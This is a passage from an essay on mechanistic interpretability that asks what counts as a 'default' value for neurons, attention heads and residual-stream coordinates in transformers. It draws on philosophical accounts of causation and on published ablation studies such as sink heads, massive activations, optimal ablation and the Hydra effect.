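A two-dimensional example shows why later weights can't make up for a shift. Divided by their lengths, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) and (3, 1) becomes about (0.95, 0.32). If we first subtract (3, 0) from both, we get (0, 4) and (0, 1), and normalization turns both into (0, 1), so the components receive the same input for both. We therefore can't expect an RMSNorm transformer to compute the same function if its stream is measured from its average.

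The one exception is that LayerNorm treats the direction of the all-ones vector differently from the rest, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. LayerNorm subtracts the average coordinate, so adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't change what the components read.

So zero is a special point on the stream's scale, but a special point need not be a default, as the example of absolute zero showed.

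Ashkboos and colleagues prove that we can rotate the stream of an RMSNorm transformer without changing its output if we make matching changes to its weights. We rotate the embeddings and everything the components write, and we apply the reverse rotation to the weights with which they read. Unlike a shift, a rotation leaves the length of every vector unchanged, so RMSNorm doesn't interfere. If the normalization includes learned scales, we first have to move them into the neighboring weights, and a LayerNorm network needs a similar conversion.

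Rotation leaves the vector of zeros unchanged, but it can change which coordinates of other vectors are zero. Suppose the stream on some text is (3, 4). One rotation turns it into (5, 0). Setting the second coordinate to zero in the original network gives (3, 0), which points in a different direction and may change the network's answer. In the rotated network the second coordinate is already zero, so the same operation does nothing. The two networks compute the same function, and that function gives us no reason to say that the second coordinate was on in one and off in the other.

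Ashkboos and colleagues use this freedom to make models smaller. They rotate the stream so that its coordinates are its principal components, the directions ordered by how much the stream varies along them. They then delete the least important of the coordinates created by the rotation. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Meta's language model Llama-2 70B and kept 99% of its performance on tasks it had not been trained for.

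*Privacy from Symmetry* also rotates vectors inside an attention head, both those that determine its attention weights and the values it averages, without changing the result. This freedom does not extend to neurons. A neuron's input weights rotate along with the stream, so its total input and activation stay the same. We can't rotate the activations of several neurons into each other, because the activation function acts on each number separately. For example, ReLU turns (3, −4) into (3, 0) but leaves (5, 0) unchanged, even though the two inputs are rotations of each other. A single neuron is therefore a definite part of the network, unlike a single coordinate of the stream.

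In trained networks, some coordinates of the residual stream are unusual, even though the mathematics suggests that information should be no more likely to lie along a coordinate than along a random direction. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rule out normalization and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as explanations. They tentatively attribute the effect to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adjusts its step size separately for each parameter.

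*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* explains the suspicion by comparing two training algorithms. If we rotate a network's parameters, train it with stochastic gradient descent, the simpler of the two, and then reverse the rotation, we get the same model as without the rotation, but with Adam we get a different one. So the special coordinates seem to come from how the network was trained, and we couldn't have predicted them from the form of its equations.

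A special coordinate may still have no off value. Suppose training with Adam leaves one coordinate near 40 on almost every text. We can pick it out from the others, but we don't yet know whether its default is 0, its usual 40, or its value one layer earlier.

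## What values components take in trained networks

Researchers have recorded the usual values of neurons, heads and stream coordinates in many trained networks, mostly to reduce the compute needed to run the networks or to make them easier to interpret. For example, a coordinate that stays near 40 on almost every text has a usual value of about 40, though its default may be different. The measurements show which values are normal in the sense of frequent. We need further argument to connect them with Hitchcock's or Hall's defaults, and the comparisons below are our own.

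### Neurons that are usually zero

Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, counted non-zero activations in T5-Base, a language model with ReLU neurons, which they trained to fill in missing stretches of web text. Before training, about half the activations are non-zero, because the weights are random and a neuron's total input is as likely to be positive as negative. After training, only 2.7% were non-zero on average, and individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%.

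That average could come from a few neurons that are always on and many that are never on. To check, Li and colleagues recorded every neuron in the first layer of a trained T5 at 409,600 token positions. About 93.5% of the neurons were active less than 10% of the time, a few were active about half the time, and none was inactive at every position. So a typical neuron in this layer outputs zero on most inputs and a positive value on the rest. The ReLU curve is also flat where its output is zero, so such a neuron is about as close as an artificial neuron gets to a diagram neuron.

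But zero can be common without serving a function. Li and colleagues also trained image classifiers on random labels, and fewer than 10% of the activations in every layer were still non-zero. Activations were also sparse when the images themselves were random. The team suspects that training causes the sparsity, since the first training steps push activations down in a simplified network. If so, zero may be a neuron's normal value only in the statistical sense.

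### Neurons that are almost never exactly zero

Most language models now use gated neurons. According to *Prox* (2026), SwiGLU is the most widely used kind and appears in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. A SwiGLU neuron's activation is SiLU(g) × u, where g and u are both computed from the residual stream. This activation is almost never exactly zero, so counting zeros is no longer very informative.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, therefore ask how many activations they can set to zero without harm. Ignoring signs, they keep the largest activations in a layer until these make up a chosen fraction of the total, and zero the rest. If the activations are 6, 3, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 and the fraction is 0.9, the total is 10, so they keep 6 and 3 and zero the other three. They then look for the largest share of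 activations they can zero while the model keeps at least 99% of its accuracy on a set of standard tests.

They applied the same procedure to other vectors, including the gate, SiLU(g), and the residual stream as the MLP reads it. These are some of their results for models without further training on instructions:

| Model | Neuron activations | Gates | Stream coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 1B** | 50% | 23% | 29% |
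| **Gemma 3 27B** | 74% | 53% | 51% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 52% | 28% | 37% |
| **Qwen2.5 32B** | 66% | 40% | 54% |

The last column is a reason not to read the first as the share of neurons that are off. Because we can rotate the stream, a zero in one of its coordinates has no special meaning, yet in three of these four models the coordinates tolerate zeroing better than the gates do. The procedure finds values that are small beside their neighbors, and replacing one small number with another rarely matters, so the result doesn't show that zero is the neuron's resting value.

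The share also varied across tasks, and Szatkowski and colleagues doubt that a cutoff tuned on one dataset will suit another. A neuron that counts as negligible on one kind of text may not be negligible on another.

Some designers put exact zeros back. Szatkowski and colleagues mention earlier attempts to convert models to ReLU or a similar curve, including *ReLU Strikes Back* by Mirzadeh and colleagues. Converting a model often takes extra training and can make it worse. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) instead multiplies each gated activation by 0 or 1. Mixture-of-experts models also have exact zeros. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer for each token, so the other 120, or 94%, contribute nothing. Its designers chose that number, so the figure would be 94% on any text and isn't evidence about what the experts do when left alone.

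### Heads that attend to the first token

A head has no flat region like a ReLU unit's, but many heads write almost nothing on most inputs. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, explain how:

1. The head scores every position it can attend to, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one.
2. If no earlier token is useful, the weight still has to go somewhere.
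3. The head gives nearly all of it to one token, usually the first in the text.
4. That token's value vector is very short, so the weighted average is short too, and the head adds little to the stream.

Suppose the first token has a value vector of length 0.1 and the others have length 2. If the head gives the first token a weight of 0.95, its output has length at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2, or about 0.2. If the head gave the first token no weight, its output could have length up to 2.

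An attention sink is a token that collects attention in this way. Guo and colleagues call a head dormant when it contributes very little at a token and active when it contributes a lot.

The first experiment used a one-layer transformer with a single head, trained on strings of 64 different symbols. The next symbol usually depended only on the present one, according to a fixed table of probabilities. But after a "t", an "e" or a space, the next symbol repeated the one before that trigger. The MLP learned the table and the head learned to copy. After ordinary symbols, the head attended to the start of the string and produced little output. Removing its output did not harm predictions after ordinary symbols, but made the copying worse than random guessing.

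Similar heads appear in real language models. In Llama 2 7B, head 25 of layer 16 is dormant on text from Wikipedia and active on code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero raised the model's loss considerably on the code and hardly at all on the Wikipedia text.

### Whether dormancy is a resting state

We think dormancy is the best candidate for a resting state that a network acquires in training, partly because of another measurement by Guo and colleagues. They added 128 randomly chosen tokens, one at a time, to the end of the same short text and recorded the scores in one layer of the model OLMo. These tokens' scores for the first token varied much less than their scores for most other tokens.

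The first token's nearly constant score works as a threshold. Softmax weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so if the first token scores 5 and ten others score 0, the first gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or 94% of the attention. If one of the ten scores 10 instead, it gets more than 99%. The head therefore attends mostly to the first token, the sink, unless another token matches well enough. This resembles Maudlin's quasi-Newtonian laws, with attention to the sink as the undisturbed course and a match as the disturbance. Hall's "nothing acts on it" can then mean that no token in the text matches what the head responds to.

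Menzies's and Hall's tests could give different defaults for Llama's head 25. If Menzies's K is this network reading code, the head is normally active, and its dormancy on prose is irrelevant. Hall's test could still make dormancy the default on code, where it is rare, because the input that triggers the head counts as a trigger even if it appears on nearly every line.

Dormancy also need not mean a write of zero. Guo and colleagues analyze a simplified network in which the head's output goes straight into the scores for the next symbol. The solutions that training favors are those where, after an ordinary symbol, the head raises or lowers every score by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The first token can bring this about by canceling the rest. Suppose it gets a weight of 0.9 and has the value (−1, 0), while another token gets 0.1 and has the value (9, 0). The head's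 output is

0.9 × (−1, 0) + 0.1 × (9, 0) = (0, 0)

If the output were (2, 2) instead, the prediction would be the same. So training here rewards outputs that have no effect, and zero is one of many such outputs.

In larger models, an idle attention head may write a constant vector. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier evidence that attending to certain sink tokens adds nearly the same vector at every position, like a bias. Such a head is idle in that its output carries no information about the text, but later components may rely on the constant.

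Some attention heads are inactive even though they don't attend mostly to a sink, such as the first token. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ways to detect inactive heads in 14 models. The methods used attention weights, value vectors or the length of a head's output. On each input, they zeroed the heads that a method picked out, and they measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When they picked heads by attention to the first token, they could zero 4.6% of heads on average while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. With the best of the other methods for each model, they could zero 12.2%. In eight of the 14 models, the best sign of inactivity was a shorter output than those of other heads in the same layer.

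Their figures for one model, OLMo 2 7B Instruct, show how much such heads can differ from the ones Guo and colleagues describe. On MMLU, about 85% of its heads gave the first token less than 8% of their attention on average, so few of them could be using it as a sink. Yet nearly 20% of its heads could be removed without much loss of accuracy. The 15% of heads with the shortest outputs included some whose outputs were almost half as long as the layer's average. Those heads were writing something, but it made little difference to the answers on MMLU, which is a coarse test of whether a head does anything.

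### Giving heads a gate

If heads use sinks because softmax leaves them no other way to be quiet, a head with a proper off position shouldn't need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained models with such a position. They multiply a head's output by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the stream at the current token. Their comparison includes several variants of a model with 15 billion parameters:

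| Variant | Average gate | Attention to first token | Largest stream value, averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No gate** | – | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| **Gate on head outputs** | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 |
| **Same, but gate can't go below 0.5** | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 |
| **Same, but gate ignores the input** | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 |
| **Gate on value vectors** | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 |

With a gate on the outputs, the sink nearly disappears. It returns almost in full in a variant that has the same extra parameters but whose gate can't go below 0.5, and so can never close. This makes the explanation more convincing. Qiu and colleagues changed the need for a sink and saw the sink change with it, which is better evidence about function than any count of how often heads are dormant.

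An attention head's resting state depends on the network's design. An inactive head without a gate attends to the first token, but one with a gate can attend to any token because the gate shrinks its output.

The gates show how the usual value and the undisturbed value can differ. Their average is 0.116, so a head's output typically shrinks to about a ninth of its size. But each gate is a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the stream, and the equation that Qiu and colleagues give has no bias, so a stream of zeros produces a gate value of 0.5. If "nothing acts on it" means zero input, the gate is half open by default, although it is usually nearly shut.

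### Very large and entirely expected

Stream values of around 1,000 occur in more than one model. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a handful of enormous values in many language models. In Llama 2 7B, they occur in only two of the stream's coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break. The largest averaged 2,556.8 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141.0. The median value averaged about 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The largest value is therefore more than 10,000 times the median, but its standard deviation is only about 6% of its average, compared with 150% for the median.

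The large values appear abruptly in layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and then shrink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports similar stability in the newer Qwen3-4B. After the large value appears, the stream at that token keeps almost the same length through the middle layers and points in almost the same direction whatever the text.

Whether such a value is deviant depends entirely on the standard we apply:

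| Default | In the layer where the value appears | In the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero** | Deviant | Deviant |
| **Value one layer earlier (inertial)** | Deviant | Default |
| **Usual value at that layer and token** | Default | Default |

An activation's size therefore doesn't show whether it is deviant, since a value of 5 would be very unusual at this location, where 2,557 is ordinary.

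When Sun and colleagues set the four largest values in Llama 2 7B to zero, its average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set those values to their averages instead, accuracy was 68.94%. Like the oxygen in Hitchcock's forest fire, these values are needed for every answer, but nobody would mention them to explain why the model gave one answer rather than another.

Massive activations seem to act as biases in the network. Sun and colleagues tested this by building biases into the attention heads, and models trained that way did not develop massive activations. The bias in these models is a constant in an equation instead of a variable in the causal model, so we don't ask for its default value. Two networks can therefore do the same job while the question of defaults arises in only one of them.

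A coordinate with a massive activation also has two common values. It is around 2,557 at one or two tokens and small everywhere else, and both values are normal where they occur. Like a car's headlights, the coordinate needs a different default for each situation. The average over all positions is a poor default. In a text of 4,096 tokens, a single value of 2,557 adds about 0.6 to the average, so the average isn't typical of either the first token or the others.

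Even without these extremes, we should not expect the residual stream to average zero. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative. If a neuron is active on 3% of tokens and its activation averages 2 on those tokens, its overall average is 0.06, so on average it adds 0.06 times its output vector to the stream. The average contributions of thousands of neurons, together with the biases, would cancel only by coincidence.

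We should also expect the stream to get longer from layer to layer. When we add vectors that point in unrelated directions, the squares of their lengths add, so 32 writes of length 1 give a total length of about √32, or 5.7. Unless later writes cancel earlier ones, a length that is normal in layer 30 would be abnormal in layer 3. An inertial default allows for both the average and the growth, because we compare the stream only with its own value one layer earlier.

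### Why a common value need not be a default

Suppose we record a component's activation on a million tokens, and a histogram of the values has one tall peak. Can we call the value at the peak the default?

The peak may depend on the texts we chose. If half of them are prose and half are code, Llama's head 25 has two common states, and adding more code makes the active one more common. The peak may also depend on which variable we plot. The total input to a ReLU neuron can be spread smoothly from −20 to 5, while its activation has a huge peak at zero because ReLU turns every negative input into zero. Many variables have no clear peak. One ordinary position in Llama 2 7B's residual stream averages −0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and its values fall on both sides of zero without clustering around any one value.

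A component's most common value may be neither inert nor useful, so finding a peak in its activations shows only which value is common. Imagine a SiLU neuron without a bias whose total input is close to −2 on most texts. Its activation is usually about −0.24, so the neuron isn't off, and −0.24 also differs from the 0 it would output if its input were zero. Its usual output may also have no function, because a bias in the next layer could cancel its effect exactly.

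Two neurons can even have identical plots and different defaults. Let n be a coordinate of the stream that equals 1 on every text, and consider

neuron A = max(0, 0 × n + 5)
neuron B = max(0, 5 × n + 0)

Neurons A and B both always output 5. If we set n to 0, A still outputs 5, while B outputs 0. If we take "nothing acts on it" in Hall's test to mean zero input, A's default is 5 and B's is 0, so B is in a deviant state on every text. B outputs 5 every time only because something makes it, like the church bell that rings every day at noon. Running more texts would not reveal the difference between the two neurons, but reading their weights or changing n would.

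## Experiments that replace a component's activation

Replacing a component's activation can show what the component does even when recordings of its usual activations do not. But we have to choose a replacement, and that choice is a hypothesis about what the component's absence would be. The three usual replacements roughly match three of the philosophers' ideas, though we drew these matches ourselves and each fails in some respect.

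### Three ideas of absence

Zero ablation fits Hall's test, in which the default is what a system does if nothing acts on it. It fits best when we replace a component's write, because a write of zero leaves the residual stream unchanged. It fits less well for an activation inside a component, because a ReLU unit with a positive bias is active even when its input is zero, and the zero point of an activation can be arbitrary. Mueller (2024) says in a footnote to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers generally don't consider zero ablation principled unless the units have a default value of 0. This is the closest we have found to anyone directly applying the philosophers' term "default value" to activations.

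Mean ablation fits Menzies's idea of normal working if we count a component's average activation as normal. But a component may never take its average value. In an example Mueller borrows from Neel Nanda, the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the center of the circle, which no text produces.

Menzies's normal course also covers the whole system. To judge whether smoking made a difference, we imagine smoking added to an otherwise normal life. Mean ablation instead replaces one component's activation with a normal value, while everything upstream still reflects a particular text. The combination may be very abnormal even if each value is common on its own.

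No state is a default in Hall's four-color automaton, so we have to work out what follows from each alternative. Resample ablation takes a similar approach, and it inserts only values that the component really takes. But it tests only the states that occur on the chosen texts, and each one carries information about another text. Suppose a head normally supplies the name of a city. If we insert its output on a text about Rome into a run on a text about Paris, we learn what happens when the head supplies the wrong city, but not what happens when it supplies no city.

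### The most common value

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) suggest that a neuron has a "default-mode" activation, typically zero, when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and departs from this value in proportion to the features it responds to. This hypothesis is much like the philosophers' distinction between default and deviant values. If it is right, replacing a neuron's activation should do harm both by removing information and by adding noise to the residual stream. The noise should get worse the further the new value is from the default, so the default should be the least harmful constant to use as a replacement.

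Their candidate for this constant is the peak of the neuron's histogram, so they sort the neuron's activations into narrow bins and insert the midpoint of the fullest bin. Their "neurons" are the coordinates of the vector that an attention head computes by averaging, before the head's last matrix turns that vector into a write.

They ablated randomly chosen neurons in steps of 10% until none were left, and measured how often the model's top prediction was correct. Mistral 7B predicts the next token, RoBERTa Large fills in hidden tokens, and ViT classifies images. These are some of the results, in percent:

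| Replacement | Mistral, half ablated | ViT, half ablated | RoBERTa, half ablated | RoBERTa, 90% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None (intact model)** | 60.1 | 80.3 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| **Most common value** | 51.3 | 47.7 | 52.6 | 6.4 |
| **Mean** | 49.7 | 48.7 | 51.1 | 10.5 |
| **Zero** | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 11.2 |
| **Resampled from random tokens or pixels** | 26.1 | 39.3 | 24.8 | 7.6 |

The most common value does best by a small margin in the two language models when half the neurons are ablated. The differences between the three constants in ViT are smaller than the variation between runs, and with 90% of RoBERTa's neurons ablated, the order of the three reverses. Resampling does badly partly because its values came from random tokens, which are not ordinary text and so probably produce unusual activations.

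The close results are unsurprising, since Pochinkov and colleagues found that most of these neurons have roughly symmetric distributions around zero, which makes the three constants nearly equal. A few neurons have two peaks, neither at zero. These would test the hypothesis better, but an experiment that ablates half of all neurons at once can't isolate their effect.

Using a head's coordinates at all is also a problem, because we can rotate the vectors that the head averages without changing what the network computes. The mean rotates with them, but the vector made of each coordinate's most common value may not. Suppose two coordinates are (0, 4) on 40% of texts, (4, 0) on 35% and (0, 0) on 25%. Zero is the most common value of each coordinate, so this method inserts (0, 0). A rotation by 45 degrees turns the three vectors into about (2.8, 2.8), (2.8, −2.8) and (0, 0). The most common value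 of both coordinates is then 2.8, so the method inserts (2.8, 2.8), which was (0, 4) before the rotation. The method would therefore assign different defaults to two networks that give the same output for every text.

### Values that never occurred in training

Zeroing a component might ruin an answer because the component supplied something the answer needed, or because later layers received a value that never occurred in training. Training adjusts how layers respond to the values they receive during training, so their response to any other value could be almost anything.

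In a hypothetical model, one component's output, a, is always between 4.9 and 5.1. A later ReLU unit computes max(0, 4 − a), so it outputs 0 on every text. The model subtracts ten times the ReLU unit's output from 7 to get a score, and answers "yes" when the score is positive.

a = 5: 7 − 10 × 0 = 7, so "yes"
a = 0: 7 − 10 × 4 = −33, so "no"

Zero ablation makes the component look vital because it activates a unit that damages the model's output. That unit stays inactive for any value the component actually takes, so mean and resample ablation have no effect.

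The problem shows up when we apply Hitchcock's principle. If 0 is the default of a, the later unit takes a deviant value when its only parent takes its default value. The causal network connecting the component to the answer is therefore not self-contained, and the answer's dependence on the component is parasitic. Hall's definition still counts the component as a cause, because the answer depends on it in the actual situation. There is some reason for this, since the component does keep the unit inactive, much as the collision with billiard ball 1 keeps ball 2 from hitting ball 3. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know where the "yes" came from.

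In a real network, we rarely know which explanation is right, but comparing different replacements helps. When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero, accuracy collapsed, but replacing them with their averages did no harm. So accuracy depends on these activations being large, but hardly on how they vary from text to text.

### Deleting information without adding any

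Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing an activation. The replacement deletes whatever information the activation carried about the text, and it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. The network may then treat the text as if it were a different one, or later layers may receive a combination of values unlike any in training.

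To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson look for the constant that keeps the ablated network's predictions closest to the original ones. They start from the component's mean activation on a set of texts and adjust it step by step. The constant is the same for every text, so it carries no information about any particular one.

They prove that no other replacement chosen independently of the text can do less harm on average. Resampling, for example, picks a constant at random, and the average harm across the possible picks can't be lower than the harm done by the best one. They conclude that any harm zero, mean or resample ablation does beyond this minimum comes from spoofing.

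Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives something to the other person. The model has to supply "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, replacing the activation with the best constant did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. If Li and Janson are right about spoofing, we can learn little about what a component contributed from most of the damage in the usual experiments.

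The choice of replacement can also change where a fact seems to be stored. In an experiment on GPT-2 XL, researchers obscured the subject of each prompt, such as "the Eiffel Tower" in a prompt about which city it is in. They then restored the original outputs of a few layers at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's lost probability this recovered. When random noise obscured the subject, no group of five attention layers at the last token recovered more than 20.2%. With a fitted constant in place of the noise, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. The groups centered on layers 15 to 23 recovered only 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% after noise, so the recovery was concentrated in fewer layers with the constant.

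Under this method, as under mean ablation, the neuron that always outputs 5 has no importance. Li and Janson intend this, since they want to measure information about the text. But a component can also contribute a constant output, and someone who asks what keeps the score high enough for the right answer would want to count the neuron.

### Whether the least harmful value is a default

The best constant also depends on how we measure harm. Suppose a component outputs 0 on 80% of texts and 10 on the rest, and the network's output is simply this number. We can compare three constants by the errors they introduce:

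| Constant | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (most common value)** | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| **2 (mean)** | 16 | 3.2 | 8 |
| **5 (midpoint)** | 25 | 5 | 5 |

Each constant is the best choice by one of the measures. The component and the texts are the same throughout, so the best constant depends only on the investigator's objective. Changing the texts would also change the best constant.

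The best constant also depends on what else we ablate. A circuit is a small part of a network that is supposed to perform some task by itself, and researchers test it by ablating everything outside it. Li and Janson note that the best constants change with the circuit, so they search for the circuit and the constants together. If these constants were defaults, a head would have a different default for every circuit that left it out.

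They don't claim to have found defaults. They want to know how well the network could have performed without the component, and replacing its activation with the best constant is a good way to measure that. A default is supposed to be the value the component would otherwise have had, whether or not that value is harmless. A heart would stop if nothing acted on it, but the rest of the body does best when the heart beats steadily. So the least harmful value is more likely to match Menzies's normal working than Hall's undisturbed state, and even then only relative to a measure of harm.

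### How the replacement changes the task

Miller and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about circuits. They reexamined the best-known one, which Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small for the Mary and John task. Wang and colleagues had ablated everything outside the circuit and measured how much of the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names remained. Using mean ablation, they found that 87% did.

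Reasonable variations on this procedure gave scores above 100% and below 0%. Resampling activations generally gave lower scores than replacing them with their mean, and ablating connections between components gave higher scores than ablating whole components. Even with the method fixed, some individual sentences gave scores of tens of thousands of percent, so the average score could be good even if the circuit behaved very differently from the full model on many sentences.

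Miller and colleagues found the reason for one such disagreement in a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew, because a compiler had written its weights. At each position in a string, this network outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries information about position that the network needs but that is the same for every string. Resample ablation leaves this information intact, so the circuit works without the connection, whereas zero ablation destroys it, so the circuit must include the connection. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this network and another like it, but all three recovered the circuits perfectly when judged by the connections that resample ablation requires.

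The positional information is like the oxygen in Hitchcock's forest fire. The connection helps explain why the network can produce a fraction at all, but it is background when we ask why the network outputs one half for this string instead of one third. Similarly, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if we want the circuit for Mary and John to include whatever makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if we take it for granted that the model outputs a name. As they later agreed in an online discussion, this holds only if the mean comes from sentences of the same kind, since an average over general web text should act much like zero.

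### Networks with few connections

More recent comparisons use networks designed to be easier to analyze. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. They also allowed only one activation in four to be non-zero at each place where a component reads, computes or writes.

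"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" searched weight-sparse models for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks while the activation of every other component was held at its mean over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predict code equally well. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

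Gao and colleagues chose the mean as a compromise between resampling activations from the training data and swapping in activations from a paired prompt. In early tests, circuits kept working much less often with resampling than with the mean. Swapping gave good scores too easily. In one task, the paired prompts differ in a variable's type but share its name, so swapping misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. Gao and colleagues admit that the mean can create unusual combinations of values, but argue that this should usually hurt a circuit's performance, so it is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.

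In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a 2026 replication, zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation for the same loss. We would expect the opposite from Li and Janson's results, where zero was the most harmful of the usual replacements. This may be because zero is an ordinary value in a network where most activations are zero. For example, if a component outputs 0 three quarters of the time and 4 otherwise, its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Small circuits need not be accurate, though, and the replication also produced evidence that the circuits do not reflect how the model performs the tasks.

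Even in these sparse models, setting an activation to zero is not always harmless. One circuit determines whether the model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. An attention head in this circuit finds the opening mark using a signal that hardly varies and is never zero. Holding this signal constant raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token over all the training data, while zero ablation raised it by 0.000147, nearly six times as much.

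The same head writes a positive number to one coordinate of the stream inside double-quoted strings, a negative number inside single-quoted strings, and almost nothing elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose this example because it is unusually clear. On the quotation task alone, the head has two settings, like the selector on the two-bulb lamp, and neither is off. A plausible off state appears only in code outside strings, so a search for defaults that used only the task's prompts would miss it.

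Gao and colleagues also tried replacing each component in a circuit with a step function, so that it could take only two values. If that works, "if this component had not been high" has one clear meaning, as it does for a neuron in a neuron diagram. The replacement often worked, though the results were noisy. Some components needed three values, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Others had activations that grew steadily over the course of a text. Replacing a component with a step function also doesn't show which of the two values is the default.

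A default seems easier to choose for a single weight than for an activation, because a weight of zero means there is no connection. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes an automatic method for ablating one weight at a time and searching for an explanation of when the weight matters. But a weight is a constant in the network's equations, so removing it produces a different causal model. Doing so shows how the mechanism works, but the activations that pass through the connection still need defaults.

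### Self-repair as preemption

An ablation can understate how much a component normally contributes, because later components may compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model often caused a later attention layer to contribute more.

"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) tests a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. It measures two effects of each layer on the score of the model's preferred answer. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score if every other layer keeps its actual output. The total effect is the change in the score when the layer's output is replaced with its output from other prompts and later layers can respond.

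We would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts it was smaller. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to the right answer's score, and later MLPs subtract 5. When we ablate the layer, a later attention layer adds 4 and the MLPs subtract only 2:

intact: 10 + 0 − 5 = 5
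ablated: 0 + 4 − 2 = 2

The layer was contributing 10 to the score, but replacing its activation lowers the score by only 3, because changes in later layers make up for 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues measured about this much compensation in the middle layers. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of its variation across prompts.

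The later attention layer is like Backup in Early Preemption, who poisons the coffee only if Assassin does not. If it compensated completely, the score would not depend on the first layer, even though the first layer produced it. Measuring the direct effect is a version of Hitchcock's active path test. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer responsible for an answer is the one that acts in the intact network or the one that compensates. Backup did not kill anyone, so if the analogy holds, the responsible layer is the one that acts in the intact network.

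The MLPs compensate differently, by suppressing the answer less once there is less to suppress. At layer 23, this accounted for almost all of the compensation. It reduces the total effect just as a backup would, but the MLPs don't take over the missing layer's job.

Hall's definition has the same difficulty here as with Early Preemption. To show that the first layer is a cause, we would have to remove the backup's readiness without changing anything else. In a transformer, this readiness lies partly in the weights, which are not events. We could instead ablate the later layer, but its output in the intact run may not be zero, so we would again have to choose a default.

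Measuring the direct effect also involves that choice. McGrath and colleagues show that reading a layer's contribution directly from its output is the same as comparing that output with zero. If the layer adds 10 to the score on this prompt and 8 on every other prompt, its direct effect is 10 compared with zero but 2 compared with its usual output.

### Causes that single ablations miss

Mueller argues that researchers who ablate one component at a time will systematically miss some causes. Suppose two neurons, A and B, both output 1, and a later unit computes min(1, A + B). The unit still outputs 1 if we zero only one neuron, but outputs 0 if we zero both. If we tested A and B separately, we would conclude that neither matters.

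In cases of preemption, we find the component that acts but overlook its backup until we ablate the first. Mueller therefore recommends ablating components in combination, and also raising the activations of inactive components to see whether that produces the behavior. Testing every combination is impossible in practice, since even 100 components form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

Hall's reductions suggest which combinations to try. If zero is the default of neurons A and B, we can set either one to zero, and the later unit then depends on the other. Both are therefore causes, like the two assassins who each add a lethal dose. A mere backup is not a cause, because it acts only in variants that aren't reductions.

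Whether we should look for backups depends on our purpose. Mueller wants to recover the full mechanism behind a behavior, which includes backups because they could matter on another text. Someone asking what produced a particular answer should leave them out.

Mueller also points out that dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. The hiker's jump depends on the boulder and the hiker's survival depends on the jump, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder. A search that keeps only components affecting the final output can therefore miss how a network builds its intermediate results. In an earlier study of how the small model Pythia 70M continues numbered lists, researchers had found a unit that promotes the next number, but nothing leading to it. Mueller looked for whatever changed that unit's activation and found units for particular numbers, then units for sequences of numbers,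 then units for increasing sequences.

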